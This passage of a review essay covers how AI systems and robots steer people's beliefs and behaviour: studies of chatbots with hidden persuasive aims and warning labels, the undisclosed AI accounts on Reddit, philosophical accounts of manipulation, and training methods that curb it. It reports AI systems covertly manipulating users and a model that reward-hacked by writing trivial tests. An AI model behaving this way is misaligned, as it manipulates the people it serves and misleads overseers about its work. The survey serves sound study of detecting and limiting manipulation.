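| It is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Views moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label | No meaningful change |
| It is an AI, and these are its instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Views moved 6.3 points | More manipulative, and the campaign's methods less acceptable |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No reliable change in how right people felt or whether they would make amends | Slightly less trust (d = −0.18 for moral trust) |
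| This reply uses this tactic (Smith and colleagues) | Beliefs moved 3.3 points, against 15.3 without warnings | Belief in its good intentions 3.5, against 5.0 without warnings |

The disclosures that reduced influence told people what the particular agent was trying to do to them. A general caution lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but they still felt they had been in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit, because the confidence interval for the caution's effect on that feeling extends to d = −0.20, beyond the 0.15 they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting.

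The large reductions are also based on self-reports, given minutes after people learned that somebody was trying to change their views. Some may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, where people picked a book they would receive, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference.

Knowing about the tactics led few people to confront the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the participants who saw the warnings. About 40% showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People were about six times as likely to argue with what it said as to challenge its motives. A commuter who has worked out what the car is doing may likewise keep letting it in, and her braking alone would not show the planner that she had worked it out.

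### What acceptance seems to depend on

People seem more willing to accept steering when it serves a goal they share. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm that was clearing bottles from a table. The robot had reason to prefer one bottle, but a person might prefer the other. The robot modelled the person as switching to the robot's apparent goal with probability α, the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeping their own. It also lost reward for as long as they disagreed. It therefore kept pursuing the better bottle when the person was adaptable, but switched to the person's choice when they were stubborn.

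The pair performed better with the adaptive robot than with one that simply obeyed. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which summarises this and two related experiments, reports that people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went to the better bottle performed best but lost people's trust. People may have received the adaptive robot better than BAIT's influence car because they also benefited when the robot succeeded at the task, and because they could overrule it by insisting. The driver in BAIT had interests that conflicted with the car's and could not overrule it in this way.

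When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, approval of the campaign's methods fell by a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and support for penalizing the campaign rose by about as much. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale. The instructions told the chatbot to conceal its purpose, so people may have objected to the secrecy more than to the persuasion. No participant used a chatbot that was told to be candid and followed that instruction.

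The stakes probably matter too, but the evidence is thin. People who enjoyed the ice cream robot's tricks risked only a few seconds of their time. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, found that moving the high point of a video of virtual agents to its end made viewers more generous in a game about sharing money. The experiment had 136 participants and mainly measured how much they gave, so it is evidence that a nudge works, but not that people would approve of it. Comparing such studies with the driving experiments can't isolate the effect of stakes, because they also differ in task, machine and kind of influence. In 2023, *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* still listed whether people accept nudges from machines as an open research question.

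### After people find out

Most of these ratings come from people who did not yet know what had happened. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants worked in groups that could include undisclosed AI teammates, and they rated their satisfaction before being asked which teammates might be AI. The 224 students in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) believed they were working with two other students and learned about the AI teammates only at the end. Their satisfaction with the team therefore doesn't show that they consented to working with an undisclosed AI.

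Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot's advice again after they learned its hidden aim. Ratings fell both among people who had seen warnings and among those who had not. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had seen no warnings, who were surprised by the news. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general also fell between the start and end of the study. However, everyone in the study had talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we cannot tell how much of that fall came from the conversation, the revelation, or answering the same questions twice.

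Behaviour changed less than opinion. In Salvi and colleagues' study, few shoppers gave up their book when they learned which books the chatbot had promoted. Those who had read a warning at the start were just as likely to give it up as those who had not.

Two other cases suggest that people's reactions depend on whether they agreed to take part. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,469 people were told how a writing assistant had shifted their opinions. More than half left comments, which the researchers describe as exceptionally positive. The participants had signed up for a study, received 50 cents for the debriefing, and were commenting on the research rather than on a product that had steered them for profit.

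Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, without the users' consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted over 1,500 comments, tailored to personal details that the AI had inferred from users' earlier posts. The forum's moderators told its members in April 2025. Users had come to the forum to have their views challenged, but they and the moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped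 study after backlash* reports that the researchers then dropped the study. People who complain in public are not a random sample of members, so the episode gives no estimate of how many members minded.

Reactions to robots and cars are even harder to judge. Mun and colleagues report no ratings collected after their drivers learned that the car had been managing their uncertainty. Smith and colleagues' participants learned that they had been steered during a conversation of seven to ten messages with a chatbot they would never meet again. The commuter would learn about months of steering on morning drives, and would meet the car again at the same merge the next day.

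## Where does teaching end and manipulation begin?

A commuter who learns that a car has been shaping her driving for months may call it manipulation. The company could reply that the car was teaching her how it drives. Both descriptions could fit the same merges, so recordings of her driving would not settle the disagreement.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Most people would think an interrogator justified in manipulating a terrorist's emotions to find out where a bomb is. Partly because of such cases, few philosophers make wrongness part of the definition. A common view is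 that manipulation is presumptively wrong, so anyone who uses it needs a good enough reason.

### Three accounts and their hardest cases

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives. Somebody who doesn't know that a salesman is trying to change her mind can neither agree to the influence nor resist it. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open.

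But some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects examples from other philosophers. In one, a father keeps telling his daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will miss a promotion. Klenk also points out that if manipulation is hidden by definition, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating once the buyer sees through him. Whether he manipulated anyone would then depend on the buyer's alertness or on luck, and the natural remedy would be to train buyers instead of restraining salesmen.

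Defenders of the definition can reply that these open cases aren't manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. The father's guilt trip fits neither label well, because his daughter could still have gone to New York and he gave her no evidence that the city was dangerous. Another option is to require only that the influencer's purpose be secret, as Smith and colleagues do when they define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious purpose, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative.

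In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. The standards are that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by feeding his jealousy. The account also covers manipulation that uses the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling a traveller about real plane crashes to keep her off a flight. She believes nothing false about the crashes, but she may give them far too much weight.

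Nagging is a hard case for this account as well, because a parent who buys the phone may be right that the nagging will otherwise continue. In a newer version from 2025, Noggle counts pressure as manipulative when it makes people act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. But the parent may sincerely judge that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

Philosophers in this tradition also disagree about whether to judge influence by the influencer's standards, as Noggle's original account does, or by objective ones. The difference matters when a robot leads someone away from a tray because its faulty sensor wrongly registers the tray as full. The person's new goal is better according to the robot's data but worse in fact.

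Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. The father would presumably have used guilt whether or not it taught his daughter anything about New York. On this account, manipulation depends on how the manipulator chooses his methods, so it is still manipulation if the victim notices it. Klenk applies the test to a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them just to increase use of the app, but not if they chose them because reminders show users why meditating is worthwhile.

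The main objection is that this account covers too much. Most advertising and a good deal of parenting would count as manipulation. So might dressing well for an interview, since the candidate probably hasn't asked whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire him. Klenk accepts this breadth and replies that manipulation is often permissible. The reply is consistent, but it means we can no longer tell whether anyone should object to a robot just from knowing that it is manipulative.

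Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a matter of degree, with clear cases at each end and no sharp line between them. It also describes Anne Barnhill's more practical suggestion to ask what feature of an influence prompted the complaint of manipulation and whether influence of that sort is a problem. Her approach suits robots well because engineers can change a feature without first agreeing on a definition.

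### Nudges and boosts

A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to word it one way or the other, so she may as well choose the wording that leads to the better decision. Tian and colleagues observe that a robot inevitably affects what people learn, because its actions are part of their experience. Robot designers can therefore make the same argument, that the robot may as well influence people for the better.

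The encyclopedia's reply is that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, a car can't avoid affecting what the commuter learns, but its makers still have to justify choosing a manoeuvre for that effect. The inevitability argument is strongest when every option steers people about equally and the designer picks the one that helps them most. It doesn't excuse a designer who could have used a neutral option, or who picked the option that helps the company most.

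Another response is to equip people better to choose for themselves, which is known as boosting. A surgeon could give both rates and explain that they describe the same risk, which would also help the patient with the next decision. Boosting preserves more of a person's control, but it takes time and effort. The patient may be too ill or frightened to learn, and a car can't teach anyone in the half-second before a collision. Somebody also has to decide which skills to teach. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot fits neither approach neatly, because it aims to make operators more capable, as a boost does, by arranging what they see, as a nudge does.

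### Why manipulation is hard to measure

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a definition. They describe four features that a definition for AI systems might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. One way to look for this incentive is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions to their effects and to its reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. The diagram is easy to draw for Tian and colleagues' arm, because the operator's beliefs appear in the reward formula. For a large trained model, it may be unclear which variables to include or how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. The model may also represent the world in terms that don't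 match those variables or that distinction.

Even a correct diagram of a system's incentives would not identify manipulation. A system may have an incentive to change people's beliefs and never act on it, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text, without being rewarded for them. A program that orders maths exercises to improve learning also has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without that incentive.

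Requiring intent separates a systematic pattern of behaviour from an accident. Without this requirement, a system that tried a harmful trick once while exploring at random could count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Under the legal scholar Hal Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw it, and benefits from it.

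Checking the last two requires access to the system's predictions and goals. These are explicit in a planner like the arm's, but not in the agent that Hong and colleagues trained to cook with people, which learned only how much reward to expect after each action. An indirect test is to change the effects of the agent's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. For example, researchers could retrain the cooking agent on recordings in which people ignore nearby plates. If it stopped leaving plates for its partner, that would suggest it had left them because of their effect on the partner.

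Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The obvious way to measure it is to ask her whether she is aware, but the question can itself prompt her to say yes, and she may be wrong about how the system works. Its designers may not understand it either. There is also no agreement on what she has to be unaware of: the machine's involvement, how it makes decisions, or how its makers trained it. Researchers can instead test how well people predict a system's behaviour, but a driver could predict every move a car makes without knowing it is meant to change her habits. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average, but warns that relying on it can backfire in particular cases.

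Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is the person as she was at the start, all learning looks suspicious, even though people change anyway and many changes are good. The alternative is to estimate how she would have changed without the system, but "without" can mean several things. For a recommender, it could mean random posts, posts in date order, a rival's service or no service at all. For the commuter, it could mean an ordinary human driver in the next lane, a car that always yields or an empty road. Each gives a different answer about whether the car has harmed her. Even with an agreed baseline, people would disagree about which changes in beliefs and preferences are harmful.

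Smith and colleagues instead measure an earlier effect, the shift in a user's beliefs, and treat it as a sign that manipulation is working. This makes sense in their experiment because they had given the chatbot a harmful aim. It would fail as a general test because a good teacher also shifts beliefs, often by more than a manipulator does.

### Built into the objective, or emerging from it

In their review of personalised robots, Andriella and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can arise. Designers build it in when they make engagement, acceptance or compliance a goal, which puts influence ahead of the user's interests before anyone uses the robot. Manipulation can also emerge later, without anyone planning it. For example, if a rehabilitation robot's model of a patient overemphasises comfort, the robot may avoid difficult exercises. The patient responds well to the easy ones, and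 her responses become evidence that she prefers them. Over months, the robot could steer her away from the therapy she came for.

Knowing whether manipulation was intended helps assign responsibility, but it doesn't determine how serious the manipulation is. A patient who misses therapy because of manipulation is harmed just as much if nobody intended it. Manipulation that emerges without intent can also be harder to detect. Andriella and colleagues point out that designers often judge a robot by engagement and acceptance, so a manipulative robot may look successful.

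The encyclopedia lists several ways to classify influence that nobody intended. One is to hold that manipulation requires a human-like intention, so software never manipulates. Another is to drop that requirement altogether. A third, between these two, is to call software manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent such influence. This view has the practical advantage that designers can act on it.

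### Five cases

The robots and agents in the table all either planned for their effect on a person or learned to produce that effect. The answers are judgements based on how each system works, not experimental results.

| Case | Do the person's beliefs become truer? | Whose goal does it serve? | Would disclosure undo the effect? | Could the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arm exaggerates its bias to teach its operator | Yes, if the robot knows how fast she learns | Hers, if she wants to steer well | In advance, it might slow her learning; afterwards, no | Only partly, because the robot has half the control |
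| A cooking agent leaves a plate near its partner | Hardly at all | The agent's, and the partner's if they share the score | Probably not | Yes, by ignoring the plate |
| The agent blocks the way to the onions | No, she learns only that onions are hard to reach | The same as for the plate | No, if she learns that tomato soup is worth more | Only by waiting or finding another way |
| An assistant that "knows best" shifts a person's goal | Not necessarily, even if the new goal is better | Hers, as the robot understands it | Only if the robot is wrong or she objects | Only partly, because the robot has half the control |
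| A drone keeps people uncertain so that they wait | No, if they had understood it correctly | The drone's | Yes, if they learn that it always gives way | Yes, but they may not know it |

The three accounts of manipulation give different verdicts:

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating arm | Manipulative | Only while she misreads what she sees | Not manipulative |
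| Plate left nearby | Borderline | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Blocked onions | Mostly open | Only if an outdated belief persists | Manipulative |
| "Knows best" assistant | Manipulative | Depends on whether the robot is right | Manipulative |
| Unpredictable drone | Manipulative | Manipulative, if it replaces knowledge with doubt | Manipulative |

The arm is the best example of misleading someone to inform her. Tian and colleagues model the operator as believing that the robot contributes nothing to the arm's movement, so she attributes the exaggerated drift to the arm alone. In the earlier worked example, where the robot doubled the apparent drift, her estimate got closer to the truth with every observation, even though she was wrong throughout about what caused the drift she saw.

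If she had known that the robot was doubling the drift, she could have halved everything she saw, and she would have learned no faster than from accurate observations. Full disclosure in advance would therefore have removed the extra speed. Disclosure afterwards would not, and she could steer the arm alone to confirm what she had learned. A general warning that the robot sometimes exaggerates, like one a sports coach might give, could preserve much of the benefit, but someone would have to test that. The defence also depends on the robot continuing until she has learned the drift correctly. If it misjudges how fast she learns and then stops, it leaves her with an error it created.

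The plate is like fruit placed at eye level in a cafeteria, since the partner can see it and walk past it. Still, Hong and colleagues note that such strategies would be unnecessary with perfectly rational partners who knew exactly what to do. They work because people tend to do whatever is convenient. The agent earned a bonus when its partner delivered the soup, but the researchers designed the task for partners who pursue the ordinary score. Under Klenk's test this is manipulative, because the agent chose the plate for its effect and would have chosen it whether or not the partner could learn anything about the bonus from it. But so little is at stake, and the plate is so easy to ignore, that it is hard to see a serious wrong.

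Blocking the onions is more forceful and more open. The partner knows that the agent is in her way, but not why. Blocking removes an option, so it looks partly like coercion. It also resembles a case that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who takes him there. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request, so he has changed her situation without changing her beliefs.

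The agent does something similar to its partner at first, but aims for a more lasting change. Hong and colleagues wanted people to keep avoiding onions after the path was clear. By then, a partner who still thinks onions are out of reach is acting on an outdated belief. The agent could not have told her about the tomato bonus, because it could only stand still, move or handle an object. But its designers could have told her, and in a real kitchen, saying that tomato soup sells for more would probably work as well as blocking her path, which would leave little excuse for blocking it.

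The drone is the one case on which all three accounts broadly agree. Its designers rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its goals, so they built in the influence. A car rewarded the same way would get the same bonus for making a commuter less confident that it is careful, whether or not her confidence was justified.

The drone might still influence people who have been told that it varies its behaviour, because they couldn't predict what it would do at the next crossing. It would probably lose this influence if they were told that it always backs off when someone insists, because the influence depends on their not being sure that they can refuse to wait. A designer might still defend a little unpredictability, for example to stop drivers from cutting off a robotaxi. The designer would then be arguing that manipulation is justified, and would need to show that a simple, firm rule wouldn't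 work.

The arm and the drone both have an incentive to change what a person believes, and both act on it, so checking only for an incentive to influence people would flag both. But the arm gets more reward as the operator's beliefs approach the truth, while the drone gets more as people become less certain. We learn more by asking which belief a system is rewarded for producing, and whether it would still get that reward if the belief were false.

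### When the robot knows best

That test works less well for preferences. An arm drifts by a definite amount that can be taught, but we have no comparable way to measure what somebody should want. The "knows best" assistant assumed it had the right answer and shifted the simulated person's goal towards it.

A paternalist would defend the robot by its results. It kept the person from choosing a tray that was too full, and her wider purpose stayed the same. Deferring to her would have meant respecting a mistaken choice. Similar arguments support a carer who distracts a confused patient from a dangerous stove. In such cases the harm can be immediate, and the person may be unable to use information about the danger.

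People who prioritize autonomy object that a good outcome is not enough. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a paternalistic manipulator imposes his own end even when that end is helping you get what you want. In his view, you are no longer free to decide whether and how to pursue your goal. Andriella and colleagues describe how people in care, education or rehabilitation may gradually come to expect a robot to decide for them if it repeatedly puts the needs it infers ahead of what they say they want.

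Autonomy is not a simple test either. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation normally leaves people to make their own choices, and that some of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Manipulation can also protect a choice someone has already made. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. Many people would accept this but still think it would have been better to help her without manipulation if possible.

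Given that qualification, both sides could agree to have the robot in the tray example point to the full trays or display a message. This would prevent the mistake as effectively as steering would, leave the person with a true belief, and let her object if the sensor was wrong. The paternalist's case is much stronger when there is no time to explain or the person cannot understand the explanation. It weakens as the robot moves from correcting a mistake about trays to changing what the person cares about, because the robot has less evidence that it is right and she has more to lose if it isn't.

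According to Andriella and colleagues, influence can be ethical if it helps people reach their own goals, is done openly, and lets them refuse it knowing what they are refusing. None of the five cases clearly meets all three conditions. The arm comes closest, and it could meet them if operators agreed in advance to a trainer that exaggerates and were able to switch it off.

### Approval after the change

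One might try to draw the line between teaching and manipulation by asking users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask them beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The judgement would then rest on what users say instead of what a designer thinks is good for them. Someone who asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics, and is later glad that it did, has little reason to object.

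The difficulty arises when someone would have refused a change beforehand but approves of it afterwards. A pupil who hates algebra may be grateful for her lessons ten years later. Bob, whom an agent converted to conspiracy theories in the earlier example, welcomes each new theory. If approval afterwards decided the matter, the agent that converted Bob would have done nothing wrong. That standard would also give designers a reason to change people more thoroughly, since someone only partly converted might still object.

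Relying only on a person's earlier judgement has the opposite problem, because it would forbid anything that people can appreciate only after trying it. We also can't simply add the earlier and later judgements together, because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, philosophers dispute whether the two are comparable at all.

A better test is whether people still approve once they know how the change came about. The pupil can go back over her lessons, check the proofs and find the reasons sound. An operator can check her understanding against how the arm behaves. A driver who waits for a drone because she thinks it might not stop has a reason to change her mind when she learns that it always stops. If people stop approving when they find out how they were influenced, that is good evidence that something was wrong with the influence.

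If a person still approves after learning how the agent changed them, the evidence is weaker. Bob might learn exactly how the software converted him and still thank it for opening his eyes, because he would judge the explanation by the standards it gave him. His approval therefore needs support from something the agent didn't shape, such as whether his new beliefs are true, whether he had a real chance to refuse, and whether people who never met the agent would find its reasons convincing. Changes in taste or values may have no truth to check, so the chance to refuse matters more. It has to come before the change, while the person still has the tastes or values that would lead them to refuse.

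## How can steering be limited by design or by law?

If nobody asks people for permission to steer them, as when a car tries to change how a commuter drives, they have no chance to refuse, and any limits have to come from engineers or legislators. Engineers can change what an agent is rewarded for, or keep the reward and block some of its actions.

### Shortening the horizon

An agent that counts only its next reward has no reason to change a person for later gain, though it may still favour clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can't learn influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers. The same limit would make it bad at planning lessons or routes.

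Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the foresight without the incentive. Their method trains an agent one step at a time on the sum of two rewards:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

The agent learns from two signals, the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens, so the agent can learn a step that helps ten moves later only if the overseer understands why it is a good step.

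In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's likely results. If the overseer is the user, this resembles the problem with chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand.

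A short horizon can also fail if the wider training process rewards long-run results, as population-based training did in the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping" to prevent this. They train several learners side by side, each with its own copy of the users, and keep moving the learners between copies. If a recommender makes its users easier to please, the next learner to serve them gets the benefit. The method assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to guarantee with real users who talk to each other.

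### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the agent plan ahead but remove the reward it would gain by changing a person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Let *Z* be the delicate part, *a* the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent scores *a* by

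$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here *R* is the total reward, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. In the earlier example of an agent that predicts a user's choices, the agent would still lose 1 point over the five rounds it spent shifting her tastes. It would get no credit for the extra 0.3 points in each round after that, so it would have no reason to start shifting them.

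The paper illustrates this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the robot scores its plans as though the person will stay put, pushing gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. But this objective gives the robot no reason to avoid knocking the person in by accident, and if that happens, it takes the short path.

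Designers have three ways to estimate what would have happened to the delicate part, *Z*. They can simulate a default policy they trust, forecast how *Z* usually changes, or treat it as fixed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news-site simulation, with users' interests as *Z*. All three slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often.

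Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate part is "stable", which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use to mean that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove this. The method also requires designers to have a causal model of the person and to observe her beliefs or preferences at least partially. Experiments alone generally can't identify the multi-step effects it relies on, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

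For a merging car, the delicate part could be the commuter's opinion of the car. The car's objective would then not reward it for teaching her to leave a gap, but would not prevent her from learning to do so from its ordinary merges. The method suits the teaching arm badly, because treating the operator's beliefs as delicate would remove the robot's incentive to teach her.

### Penalising shifts in preference

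Designers can also penalize a recommender for the changes it causes in users' preferences, whether or not it gains from them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. Designers can then test the recommender on simulated users before releasing it.

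To decide which changes to penalise, they name two courses of preference that they consider reasonably safe. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, $u_0$. In the other, they develop as they would if she saw random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The new objective adds the value of the recommended items under both:

$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi})+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

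The first term measures how engaging the items are to the user as she is now, under recommender π. The other two, weighted by ν, measure how engaging the same items would have been to her under each safe course. A recommender that changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones scores well on the first term but badly on the others.

In the simulation, the recommenders had these average totals over each user's interactions:

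| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. The sum of its three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise shows that the training worked. Whether users were better off depends on whether the two safe courses are good standards.

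In practice, designers would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the recommender with the penalty still had a much higher total than the one without it (15.52 against 3.36). However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly understated the harm from the unpenalised one.

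The simulated users had preferences along a single dimension, and the researchers made some preferences easier to satisfy to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate. Real preferences are more complicated, and nobody can observe them directly to check the estimates. The method also penalises welcome changes, such as discovering a love of opera through the recommender, because they too depart from both safe courses.

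### Keeping people's options open

Instead of discouraging change, a designer can reward an agent for leaving people able to do many things. This ability is called empowerment, and researchers usually measure it as the mutual information between a person's actions *A* and a later state *S*:

$$E=I(A;S)$$

Empowerment measures how much an observer can learn about what happens next from a person's actions. A person who chooses evenly among four open doors has 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if three of the doors are locked.

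Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They take code that people have written and train the assistant to continue it only as long as a language model can readily predict the continuation. The assistant learns to write routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results don't directly measure how much control people had. The assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, so people may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less. Approval is also a doubtful sign of empowerment, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found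 that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

Empowering one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grid worlds where boxes could block the way. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds. A self-driving car might do the same to the commuter if it gave its passenger more options by taking gaps the commuter would have used. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the choice of objective mattered a lot. The simulated bystanders followed fixed policies, so the study can't show how people would adapt to being blocked repeatedly.

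Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that covers everyone affected. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate *C*, the probability that the person would reach it, discounted for delay. Her power, in bits, is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, she has 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain goal. They then combine people's power in a way that favours equality:

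$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With ξ set to 1, the total is 1 if two people have 2 bits each, and about −0.09 if one has 4 bits and the other has none.

The usual measure of people's power assumes that they make full use of their options. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how people actually behave, including what they know about the machine. The drone keeps people unsure whether it will back off, so someone who doesn't know she can go first may never do so, which would count as a loss of power under their measure.

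The measure also does not depend on which goals a person actually has, so an agent gains nothing just by making her easier to please. Heitzig and Potham defend this by arguing that people's goals change and are hard to identify. But a goal she would never choose counts as much as the one she cares about most. An example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows the problem, though it was written to make a different point. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Refusing would help her keep her resolution but reduce her options, so an assistant that maximised her options would have a reason to ignore this instruction. Heitzig and Potham's work is purely theoretical so far, and they leave tests of the measure to a companion paper.

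### Influence within safe limits

Some engineers accept influence and limit the damage it can do. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, let a robot influence somebody only while it still has a safe way out. Their method, SLIDE, gives each situation *x* a value:

$$V(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\;\min\big\{l(x),\;\min_{u_R}\max_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U_H(\mathbf u_R)}V(x^{+})\big\}\Big\}$$

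The function *g* is positive in a collision, and *l* is zero or negative once the robot reaches its goal. The robot picks its move $u_R$ assuming the person will make the worst plausible move $u_H$, and $x^{+}$ is the situation that follows. If *V* is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal without a collision even if the person makes that move.

SLIDE accounts for the robot's influence on the person by making the set of plausible human moves, $\mathcal U_H$, depend on the robot's plan. It leaves out moves to which its model assigns a low probability given what the robot is about to do, whereas a very cautious robot would prepare for anything a person could physically do.

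In the tests, a robot arm and a simulated person each reached for one of two mugs and two bottles. The person usually switched to the other kind of object if the robot seemed to be after the same kind. Each controller had 1,000 trials:

| Controller | Trials with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 3.5 seconds |
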